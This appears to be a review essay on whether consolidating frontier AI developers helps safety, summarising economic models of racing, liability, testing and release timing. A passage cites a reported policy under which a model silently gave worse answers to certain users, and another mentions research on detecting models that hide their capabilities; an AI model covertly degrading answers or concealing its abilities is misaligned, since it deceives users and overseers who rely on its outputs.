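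In this game, a merger that turns five firms into four raises safety spending by a quarter if the merged firm keeps spending as much as its two predecessors did. That is a strong condition, because management may not put the savings from a merger back into AI. If the five firms were equal and the merged firm cuts its combined budget by more than half, the industry spends less on safety than before, even though safety gets a larger share of the total.

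Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also ask what happens when every firm has more to spend. AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Below that number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they expect to lose by achieving it but race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend on safety as well as speed. Restricting everyone's computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Even so, the three researchers claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and they make the same claim for a cautious public project that enters the race.

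According to Dziuda, a firm may race towards something it expects to be bad for it because a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result about timing. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow anyone down.

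Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that racing is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. Much depends on how far the developer's own speed adds to the danger. A firm gains very little by holding back if four rivals would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. But if the firm itself is the most likely cause, holding back would reduce the risk, and racing may be foolish on purely selfish grounds. A merger moves the remaining firms towards the second situation because each then accounts for more of the total danger.

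### Why two rivals might be the worst number

Polborn had reached a less favourable conclusion about mergers a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, N players each decide how loosely to restrict a risky technology, which for AI means how much the system may do independently. Looser restrictions make a player's technology more powerful in the contest that follows, but beyond some unknown level of looseness the technology causes a catastrophe for everybody. Whether this happens depends on the player with the loosest restrictions.

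In any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all choose the same level of restrictions, because a player stricter than the loosest one could loosen its restrictions to match and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk. The player who most wants to win determines which levels are stable. If a cautious firm took over the most reckless one and imposed its own priorities, the whole industry could therefore become more careful. A merger between two cautious firms would only reduce the number of players.

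Changing N can make matters worse. Let a catastrophe cost 1 and let winning be worth π to the keenest player. Polborn shows that a level of restriction can be an equilibrium only if loosening it slightly would raise the danger by at least a certain amount. In simplified form, that amount is proportional to

π(N − 1) / [N(N + π)].

A larger value means more pressure to be reckless. With a single developer (N = 1), the pressure is zero, so this is the safest case. With π = 0.5, the pressure is highest at two rivals and falls as more join, because in a larger field a slight loosening of safety is less likely to change who wins, but the player who loosens still bears the full risk. A merger that turns five firms into four would then increase recklessness, as would each later merger until two firms were left. Merging those two would reduce the pressure to zero.

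This result requires that the most eager player value winning less than it fears a catastrophe, which means a π below 1. When π is 1, two rivals and three are equally bad. When π is 10, the pressure is highest with four rivals. A manager who sees catastrophe as a scandal and winning as control of a vast market could easily have a π above 1.

Firms in this model spend no money on restraint, so extra rivals cannot shrink their safety budgets, as they do when firms divide a fixed pool. The model is better suited to decisions such as how much autonomy to give an AI agent than to decisions about how many testers to hire.

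### Three laboratories in 18 months

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds a numerical model of the race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge grows every month, so laboratories in a slower race have more of it when they reach each level of capability. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

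Gan's "value of a month", V, is the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes. If one rule bound every laboratory, delay would be worthwhile for the industry as long as V was at least r, the monthly rate at which the laboratories discount future profit. A laboratory acting alone accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is Nr instead of r because each laboratory bears only 1/N of the danger it creates but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The second term is what a laboratory can gain at the expense of its N − 1 rivals. With three laboratories, the threshold is 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule.

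The three laboratories therefore finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. Two racing laboratories take 27.7 months, with a 53 percent chance, and four or five take 14.6 months, with an 81 percent chance.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would reproduce them, and he describes the numbers as illustrative. The 69 months and the results for other numbers of laboratories follow from the model, but they depend on those inputs. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, so people who think the risk is that low can't get an answer from this version of the model.

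The figures for Polborn's model come from his formula with the contest's sensitivity to strength set to 1.

| Rivals | Armstrong and colleagues: expected safety | Polborn: pressure to be reckless, π = 0.5 | Polborn: pressure to be reckless, π = 10 | Gan: chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.073 | 0.53 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.54 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.51 | 75% |
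| 2 | 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.42 | 53% |

If the American frontier has five developers, the most likely next step is a merger that leaves four. In Gan's scenario, that merger has no effect, because laboratories put 95 percent of their computing power into research whether there are four or five of them. That is the most they can use for research after setting aside 5 percent for safety. The benefit comes from a later merger that reduces three laboratories to two.

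The effect of the number of laboratories also depends on how danger is assigned to them. In the main version, the total danger at a given pace is the same for any number of laboratories, and each contributes an equal share. A merger therefore reduces danger only by making the remaining laboratories slow down, because each then bears more of the risk it creates.

In another version, every laboratory's project carries a fixed amount of danger. The threshold for accepting a delay is highest with three laboratories, at 8.3 percent a month, and falls to about 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. A merger that reduces five laboratories to four therefore makes each remaining one slightly less willing to accept a delay. Total risk still falls in the cases Gan calculated, because there is one fewer dangerous project, but this benefit disappears if the merged company keeps developing both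 lines of models. In Gan's model, each laboratory also has the same computing power however many laboratories there are, whereas a real merged company could use both companies' chips to develop one AI model faster.

With the safety share held at 5 percent, a merger cannot increase the portion of computing power that goes to safety. It can only add time, which matters because testers would have 27.7 months instead of 18 to examine a succession of increasingly capable AI models. The model does not cover whether the company would hire more testers.

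In Gan's model, requiring all three laboratories to raise their safety share to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 53.6 percent, about what a merger from three to two achieves. The laboratories offset part of the gain by racing harder, raising their research share from 50 percent to 75 percent. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on their pace.

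Models differ on whether one cautious company can slow the others. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, rivals should slow down when a firm makes a convincing commitment to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the number of laboratories, N. Rivals slow down in response to a small amount of restraint only if the ratio of the prize to what each laboratory has at stake regardless of who wins exceeds N(N − 2). Gan sets this ratio at 3. With two laboratories, N(N − 2) is 0, so the rival slows down. With three it is 3, so rivals don't react. With four it is 8, and rivals would speed up if they were not already at their limit. A merger could thus make a voluntary safety policy more effective by reducing the number of competitors, even if it did not persuade any laboratory to adopt one.

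### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps and immediately earned more points. If the opponent chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 points instead of 1, and if the opponent chose Unsafe, it earned 2 instead of 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending before each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

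The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they detected no difference. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and it didn't.

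The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The results about falling behind come from post hoc analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The effect of position was less clear. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but that estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead did not reduce Unsafe play.

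The experiment can't show what a merger would do, because every race had exactly two players. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the models hurts everyone. Still, Fernández Domingos and Han draw attention to how leaders and laggards may behave differently, which an average over all teams can hide. A merger that puts one developer far ahead might ease the pressure on it while tempting those behind to skimp on safety.

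In Armstrong's model, the laggards' behaviour doesn't matter because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a developer in fourth place can also release a dangerous model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this problem for states. It finds that a state that is behind holds off from using a risky technology for as long as it stays behind, provided that its capabilities are weak or the hostility between the rivals is moderate. This is somewhat reassuring about a weak fifth developer, but less so about a strong second one.

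### Foreign rivals and a single Western project

A merger between two American developers leaves the Chinese developers racing. In Armstrong's model, one merger raises expected safety from 0.17 to 0.20 if the teams are the five American developers in the first section's table, but only from 0.10 to 0.11 if they are all nine developers in the table.

Some AI governance proposals would combine all Western frontier development into one project. Davidson and Hadshar's essay on the idea covers racing, security against theft and the concentration of power. They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project might still compete, and government regulation could restrain separate companies without combining them. Rivals also have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research, and a single project would lack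 those reasons.

Combining Western AI developers into a single project would have an unclear effect on the race with China. Pooling their computing power would probably speed up the American side. This could reduce racing, because a country with a longer lead can pause later, when the systems are more dangerous, without being overtaken. But China might respond by combining its own developers or by trying harder to steal the American models. A huge project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder even with a comfortable lead.

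In Armstrong's formula, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, and a single project could increase both. If a Western project doubled both its lead over China and the enmity between them, it would be no safer than before.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess, which they hold with little confidence, is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give a small group too much power and raise the risk of a coup. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) sees a dilemma for governments. A monopoly that is too big to fail could weaken the government's ability to protect national security, while a more decentralized market could make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on good safety practice.

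How one judges a single project depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10 percent, and they acknowledge that a higher estimate could make a single project the better choice. In Gan's model, racing laboratories face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of danger, slowing the race might justify even a large concentration of power.

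## Competing on safety: why fewer rivals may mean less testing

Rivals can also compete on safety. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for its website, and two developers offer models of similar ability. If one can show that it tested its model more thoroughly, it wins the contract, and the other has a reason to test more next time. If the two merge, the bank has to take what the merged company sells, and the company no longer has that reason to test more.

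This argument holds only if customers value safety, can tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, and can switch to another developer. Each condition is doubtful for at least part of the frontier AI market. Even if customers value safety and can judge it perfectly, in the standard law and economics theory the number of rivals does not affect how safe firms make their products.

### Why the number of firms might not matter

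*Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) sets out the standard theory. A firm spends c(x) on each unit to reach safety level x, and each unit then causes an expected harm of h(x). Customers who know h(x) pay that much less for the product, so the firm in effect bears the harm. It therefore chooses x to minimise c(x) + h(x), and neither term depends on how many rivals it has. A monopolist sells too little, but its product is as safe as it would be if the firm had rivals.

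This holds if the firm pays for safety unit by unit, as with a better lock on every door. Testing an AI model is more like testing a drug, which is one of Daughety and Reinganum's examples of safety spending that comes before any sales. The cost is then much the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million, so a firm's sales affect how much testing is worthwhile. Suppose a firm with sales of q spends x on testing and bears an expected loss of h/x on each sale, where h is now a constant. It minimises

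x + hq/x, which gives x = √(hq).

A firm with four times the sales can justify spending twice as much on testing. If two equal firms merge, keep all their customers and drop one of their two models, the merged firm spends about 1.41 times as much on testing as each did before. Every customer gets a better-tested model, but total spending on testing falls by about 29 percent. This example assumes the firms don't compete on safety, so any effect of rivalry would be additional.

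### Who asks for safety

In its May 2026 paper on AI markets, CNAS divides the uses of AI into business, consumer, government and the developer's own internal work. It expects businesses and governments to be the more cautious buyers. Consumers often know much less than the seller, and their use can put other people at risk. When a developer uses a model internally, it has no customer to ask for tests.

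CNAS drew on dozens of confidential interviews, including with businesses that use AI and firms that invest in it. But its account of who wants safety is an argument about incentives, and it does not establish that developers with better testing win more contracts, pay less for insurance or raise money more cheaply. CNAS's recommendations suggest that it finds the current rewards for safety too weak. It wants developers to disclose more so that customers and investors can act on the information, and governments to favour safe products when they buy. Insurers could reward testing directly by charging less to cover well-tested models, but CNAS treats AI insurance as a market that policy still has to help create.

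Many people AI might harm are not customers. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues give the example of non-consensual intimate images, where the victim is not the person using the system. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace.

The testing formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If customers bear a share s of the harm and the firm pays for none of the rest, the firm chooses x = √(shq). When customers bear a quarter of the harm, the firm does half as much testing as it would if they bore all of it. When they bear 1 percent, as they might with an engineered pandemic, it does a tenth as much. Extra rivals don't fix this, because they compete for customers, and so are more likely to test whether a model leaks data or gives bad legal advice than whether it helps people make weapons.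 OpenAI and Anthropic probably run virology tests more because of their own policies and fear of regulation or scandal than because of customers.

Liability can fill some of the gap. In an earlier paper, *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (2005), Daughety and Reinganum show that making firms pay for harm to bystanders can lead to safer products, which also benefits customers. But a safer product sells more and so exposes more bystanders. Exposing more bystanders per sale makes a liable firm more careful only if greater safety reduces the total it pays for harming them.

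### What customers can see

A firm spends nothing on safety if customers can't observe it and the firm isn't liable for harm, and sensible customers expect this. Daughety and Reinganum make this point in a footnote to the standard theory, but for AI it may be the most important point in the chapter, because having more rivals gives a developer no more reason to run tests that customers can't observe.

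Customers of frontier developers can see some of the testing in system cards, although scores from different companies are often hard to compare. A company competing for cautious customers therefore has more reason to run tests whose results it can publish than to pay for a month of open-ended searching that produces no scores to report.

A model can also change after the sale. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski recounts a 2026 dispute over an Anthropic policy under which a model could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers learned of it and complained. The policy had nothing to do with safety testing, but customers might not have noticed the change by using the product.

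Customers may also judge the industry as a whole. An executive who reads about a chatbot disaster may become wary of every chatbot, including well-tested ones. Baniak, Guse and Grajzl (2014), in *Producer Liability and Competition Policy*, study firms that share a reputation in this way and find that their incentive to take precautions depends on market structure.

Suppose customers can't tell developers apart, so they pay according to the industry's average safety. With n equal firms, an improvement by one raises that average by only 1/n as much. One of five firms can therefore charge its own customers for only a fifth of any improvement it makes. If a merger leaves four firms, it can charge for a quarter. In this case, the merger strengthens the incentive to test, which is the opposite of what happened with the bank.

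### Easy switching and thin margins

A customer who has built its software around one developer's model can't easily leave, so other developers have little to gain by courting it. Easier switching should help, but it also tends to reduce profits. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, find that a firm gains less from keeping a good reputation when products become more alike.

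Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping some tests, but the public would certainly find out and a million customers would leave. If the developer expects $20 in profit from each customer, it would lose $20 million, so skipping the tests would cost more than it saves. If competition has cut the expected profit to $5 per customer, the developer would lose only $5 million and would make more money by skipping them.

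Daughety and Reinganum's 2005 model includes both effects. Firms first choose how much to spend on safety and then how much to sell. A safer product has lower accident costs and also leads rivals to produce less, which Daughety and Reinganum call the "business-stealing" effect. As products become closer substitutes, each firm's safety effort first falls because it sells less, then rises because being safer takes more business from rivals, but it never returns to the level a monopolist would choose.

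In this model, adding a firm always lowers each firm's safety effort, however similar the products are. This contradicts the simple version of the argument, that more rivals make a firm test more. Rivalry can still push safety spending above what is best for society when three or more firms sell very similar products, because some of the spending only moves customers from one firm to another. This never happens with two firms.

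These results assume that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. If they compete on price instead, rivals respond to a safer product by cutting their prices, which makes safety less profitable. Frontier developers compete in both ways, since they set prices but a shortage of computing power can also limit how much they produce.

### One AI provider and its competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a similar approach to AI. In its setup, one provider sells m firms access to a language model, which they use in competing products. For example, the firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency, not the provider, pays for such accidents.

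The provider and the firms can all make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's data helps every firm, while a firm's own data helps only that firm but suits its task better. If the provider collects n data points and a firm collects k, the firm's avoidable accident cost on each unit it sells is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here b is how costly accidents are, ρ (between 0 and 1) is how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's task, and β, the learning exponent, is how quickly more data helps. A firm wants the total in the brackets to reach

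k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a data point and A is how much the firm's profit rises when its cost per unit falls by one. The firm collects whatever the provider hasn't already supplied, k_m − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has supplied enough.

Competition comes in through A:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq* / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))].

M is the size of the market, q* is each firm's sales per customer, and γ measures how substitutable the products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m firms, each firm's sales are proportional to 1/(2 + γ(m − 1)), so they fall as more firms enter the market.

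To find the investment that would maximise the profit of the whole industry, Tsoy replaces A with a smaller number. The ratio of A to that number is

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

The difference arises because firms take business from one another. A firm that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs and sells more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. The firm counts the whole gain, while a cartel of all the firms would subtract the rivals' losses. With γ at 0.8, those losses are 40 percent of the gain when there are two firms and 73 percent when there are five. As in the bank's story, each firm in the model invests in safety partly to win customers from the others.

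The provider, by contrast, collects data that helps all m firms, but it has to bargain with each one over the access fee and keeps only a fraction φ of the benefit. If it charges subscriptions and the firms still collect some data of their own, it collects φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount of data that would maximise industry profit. If φ and ρ are both one half, it collects a quarter of that amount. The chatbots are no less safe as long as the firms still collect their own data, because each firm makes up the shortfall, but all m firms then pay separately for work that the provider could have done once.

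### Each firm's effort and the total

The table uses Tsoy's formulas with γ = 0.8, β = 1 and a negligible contribution from the provider. The second and third columns are indexed so that each firm's data in a two-firm market equals 100.

| Firms | Data per firm | Total data | Data per firm, as a multiple of the profit-maximising amount for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1.29 |
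| 3 | 92 | 276 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 85 | 342 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 80 | 399 | 1.91 |

Going from two firms to five cuts each firm's investment by about 20 percent but doubles total investment. A merger that takes five firms to four raises each firm's investment by 7 percent but lowers the total by 14 percent. People can therefore cite the total to argue that competition is good for safety, or the amount per firm to argue that it is bad.

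The amount of data per firm matters more to chatbot users than the industry total, because a firm's data protects only its own product. With five firms instead of two, each firm has a fifth less data, which at β = 1 raises avoidable accident cost per unit sold by 25 percent. The five firms also sell about 35 percent more in total than the two do. Total avoidable accident cost therefore rises by about 69 percent, even though the industry spends twice as much on preventing accidents.

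Tsoy assumes at least two firms. Setting m = 1 in the same formula gives a monopolist that collects 8 percent more data than each of two rivals, but 46 percent less than the two combined. The monopolist has no rivals to take customers from, but it still has a reason to collect data because it has to pay for its accidents.

These firms are the provider's customers, so the table does not describe a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and concludes that their number affects the fees they can charge but not how much anyone invests in safety. This seems to conflict with his formula for the provider, in which investment grows with the number of firms it serves. If two providers split the customers equally and ρ is one half, each collects about a quarter of the data that a single provider would, so together they collect about half as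 much. By that reasoning, merging them would double the providers' total investment.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors that become predictably rarer as data accumulates. Collecting training data overlaps only a little with testing. Tsoy mentions red-teaming as one way to collect the data, but a firm could buy a great deal of safety training without checking for dangers it hadn't thought of.

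### What a firm without rivals would do

A monopolist can still lose customers who decide not to buy at all. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributed the problem with a monopolist's choice of quality to the limited information in prices. A firm that charges everyone the same price learns what quality is worth to the customer who is only just willing to buy, but not to those who would have bought anyway.

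Suppose a developer has 100 business customers and another round of testing costs $50,000. The most reluctant customer would pay $200 more for the better-tested model, while the average customer values the testing at $1,000. The developer can raise its price by only $200 without losing anyone. That would bring in $20,000, which doesn't cover the cost, so the developer doesn't test, even though the testing is worth $100,000 to its customers. If instead the most reluctant customer is a hospital that would pay $1,000 more, and the average customer values the testing at $200, the developer earns an extra $100,000 by testing, although the testing is worth only $20,000 to its customers.

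A monopolist may supply too little safety or too much, even before counting harm to people other than its customers. For AI, this depends largely on who has not yet bought. If the holdouts are mostly hospitals, banks and government departments, a monopolist that wants to grow has to satisfy the most cautious buyers. It has less reason to do so once they have all signed up and can't easily leave.

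According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) showed that a monopolist protected from challengers has less reason than a competitive firm to invest in a better production process. The monopolist already profits from the old process, so it gains only the extra profit from the new one. If a developer earns $100 million from its current model and would earn $120 million with a much cheaper way of finding faults, the new method is worth $20 million to it. A firm that earns almost nothing, and could use the method to take over the market, would gain far more.

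The ranking can reverse when the innovation is a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that would sell both the old and new versions with an innovator whose rival sells the old one. In one of its models, the monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate if and only if the new product is higher quality. A safer model would often be a higher-quality product, whereas a cheaper testing method is closer to Arrow's case. A merger could therefore strengthen a developer's incentive to release a safer model but weaken its incentive to invent new ways of testing.

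### More researchers and more models

Konwinski opposes concentration because he thinks safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, where many people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If AI could endanger humanity, he argues, more of the best researchers should be studying the danger. Most of them can work at the frontier only by joining one of a few closed companies, and universities have almost no access to the most advanced systems. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons with frontier-scale computing power. He concedes that it could not match the largest developers' budgets, but he expects it to explore evaluations and other lines of research that they overlook.

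Every additional developer also adds models that someone has to test. Suppose five developers have one model each, ten independent outside teams are divided evenly among them, and each team has a 0.40 chance of finding a given fault. With two teams per model, the chance that at least one finds it is 0.64. If the number of developers doubles but there are still only ten teams, each model gets one team and the chance falls to 0.40. The new developers would have to bring enough additional testers to prevent that drop. If they release open-weight models, anyone with enough technical skill can also remove the safeguards, as CNAS points out.

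This dilution affects work that teams must repeat for every model, such as attacking its particular safeguards. It matters much less for research that carries over between models, such as a way to detect when a model is hiding what it can do. Konwinski's argument is strongest for this second kind of research, but it supports giving more researchers access, which doesn't require more developers. One large company that opened its best models to a hundred universities would give the field more people to find and correct errors than five companies that gave access only to their own staff.

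## Release now or test first: when rivals wait for each other's results

A developer can find out whether its new AI system is dangerous by testing it before release or by waiting to see what happens when a rival releases a similar one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes both options in a model of when firms release. It represents testing before release explicitly, whereas most of the racing models include only "safety" or "speed".

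### One firm's choice

In the version with a single firm, an AI system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns the firm a profit of 1 in each of two periods. An unsafe one causes a disaster in the period when the firm releases it, and the firm then pays a liability of L and withdraws the system. The firm can spend the first period testing instead of releasing. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, and it catches an unsafe one with probability β.

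If both periods count equally, releasing at once is worth

2(1 − λ) − λL,

and testing first is worth

(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L.

Testing costs the firm a period of profit but spares it liability for any unsafe system the test catches. As long as the test catches more than half of unsafe systems, the firm releases at once if λ is below 1/(1 + βL), never releases if λ is above 1/(1 + (1 − β)L), and tests first if λ is between the two.

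With a liability of 3 and a test that catches 80 percent of unsafe systems, the firm releases at once if the chance that its system is unsafe is below 29 percent, tests first if it is between 29 and 62.5 percent, and abandons the system if it is higher. At 20 percent, for example, releasing at once is worth 1.00 and testing first is worth 0.68. At 40 percent, releasing at once is worth 0 and testing first is worth 0.36. If the test catches less than half of unsafe systems, the firm never tests. It then releases at once if the chance is below 40 percent and abandons the system if it is higher.

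Doubling the liability to 6 lowers the firm's testing range to between 17 and 45 percent. The firm now tests some systems it would have released untested and abandons some it would have tested.

Society also counts the benefit to customers, C, and the full harm of a disaster, D. Choi and colleagues show that the firm makes the choices society would want if L = D/(1 + C). If C is 1 and D is 30, the right liability is 15. Society would want immediate release only if the chance of danger is below 8 percent, and no release at all if it is above 25 percent. A firm with a liability of 3 would release a system without testing it even at a 27 percent chance of danger, when society would not want it released at all.

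The law may be unable to close this gap. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that no single firm could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, so in practice its liability is limited to what it can pay. It cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A firm that could pay $1 trillion would cover a sixteenth of that.

### Why two rivals may both skip the test

If two firms release at the same time, each gets half the market. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps a share k of the market when the other arrives, where k is more than half. The firms' risks may be related because their systems use similar methods. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when one system's safety is independent of the other's, to 1, when both are safe or both are unsafe.

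The pressure to skip testing is easiest to see when the test is perfect, because an early release then reveals nothing that testing wouldn't. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of danger, a liability of 3, perfectly correlated risks and a first mover that keeps 80 percent of the market. Selling an untested system for one period loses 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 = 0.2 on average, so a single firm would test. But a firm that releases before its rival gains 30 percentage points of the later market whenever both systems are safe, which is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, slightly more than the loss.

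The rival reasons the same way. A firm also loses less by matching an early release than by releasing early alone, because two firms that both release early split the first-period loss and lose only 0.1 each. Both therefore release untested systems. Each ends up with half the market, as it would have if both had tested, but is 0.1 worse off.

If the risks are independent, both systems are safe only 49 percent of the time and the head start is worth 0.147. That is too little to justify releasing alone, but enough to justify releasing if the rival does. Both firms may test, or both may release because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. Similar systems make a race more likely because when one firm's system is safe, its rival's is more likely to be safe too.

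The same thing can happen with the 80 percent test. The payoffs below are for a 35 percent chance of danger, perfectly correlated risks and a first mover that keeps 90 percent of the market.

| The firm's choice | Its profit if the rival releases | Its profit if the rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0.125 | 0.185 |
| Test first | 0.065 | 0.136 |

Releasing is better whatever the rival does, yet both firms would earn more if both tested.

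### Why each may wait for the other

Suppose now that the first mover keeps only 60 percent of the market and the chance of danger is 33 percent. If the rival releases, a firm earns 0.175 by also releasing and 0.268 by waiting. Waiting gives up ten points of market share but avoids the risk, because the firm enters only if the rival's system proves safe. If the rival waits, a firm earns 0.082 by releasing alone and 0.157 by testing. Both firms therefore wait and earn a combined profit of 0.314, although they would have earned 0.350 if both had released immediately.

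Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because it is bad for the firms' combined profit. It looks rather good for safety, though, since both firms spend the first period testing.

The outcome looks worse when one firm does go first. At a 30 percent chance of danger, with everything else the same, the firm that releases earns 0.22 and the one that waits earns 0.28. The waiting firm free rides, learning from the first firm's release without bearing any of the risk. It also has no use for its own test, because the risks are perfectly correlated and the release has already shown whether its system is dangerous. Testing is free in this model, but a firm that had to pay for it would skip it. Neither system then gets a useful test before the first one reaches the public.

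Free riding of this kind requires the firms' risks to be fairly similar. In the example with a 35 percent chance of danger, a clean result from the 80 percent test lowers a firm's estimate to about 10 percent. If the rival's system then causes a disaster, the estimate rises to 19 percent when the correlation between the firms' risks is 0.3, and to 29 percent when it is 0.5. The firm breaks even on a one-period release at 25 percent, so it holds back after its rival's disaster only if the correlation is above about 0.42.

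A firm can have a reason to wait even when the risks are unrelated. If moving first brings little advantage and the rival's system will probably fail, the firm that waits may get the whole market.

### From racing to waiting to giving up

Choi and colleagues map out the general case by setting the liability equal to one period's profit. If the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market, a race can occur when the chance of danger is between 50 and about 62 percent, and too much waiting can occur between about 62 and 73 percent. Above 73 percent, no firm releases in the first period, whether or not the firms coordinate. If the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market, the shift from racing to waiting comes at about a 55 percent chance of danger.

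Each problem appears only for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation. These boundaries don't cover races driven purely by fear of missing out, which can also occur in the waiting regime. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues assume that competition slightly reduces profits. In the racing case they examine, this widens the conditions under which both firms are bound to release early.

These percentages seem implausibly high for a product anyone would consider selling, but they depend on the liability. Competition distorts the decision only when λ is above 1/(1 + L), because below that even coordinating firms would release at once. With a liability of 99 times one period's profit, that threshold is 1 percent.

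How much a first mover gains is disputed. Choi and colleagues expect a lasting advantage because users supply data that improves the model, developers use their own models to build the next ones, and customers find it costly to switch. They also cite research suggesting that the data advantage is weaker where rivals can get the same data or where learning soon levels off. According to a Lawfare commentary, AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant, and rivals quickly copy what a leader has learned. The short leads on Epoch AI's index fit the commentary's view better. If that view is right, frontier developers have less reason to race and more reason to let a rival release first.

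### What a merger changes

Choi and colleagues compare the rivals with two firms that choose their release dates to maximise joint profit but still keep their test results to themselves. Judged by joint profit, this coordination removes both distortions, so the firms now test in the race example but stop testing and release in the waiting example.

A full merger goes further, because the two teams can see each other's results. When two separate firms test for the same danger, each releases unless its own test catches it. The danger stays off the market only if both tests catch it. If each test does so with probability 0.8, that probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A merged company that acts on a single test stops the danger with probability 0.80. If it keeps both teams and either can block release, the probability rises to 0.96, if the tests miss independently, as Choi and colleagues assume.

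Putting those accuracies into the single-firm formula gives the last two rows of this table.

| | Race example: what happens, and chance of disaster | Waiting example: what happens, and chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | Both release, 35% | Both test, 12% |
| Two firms that coordinate release dates only | Both test, 13% | Both release, 33% |
| Merged company, one test | Tests, 7% | Tests, 7% |
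| Merged company, two tests with pooled results | Tests, 1.4% | Tests, 1.3% |

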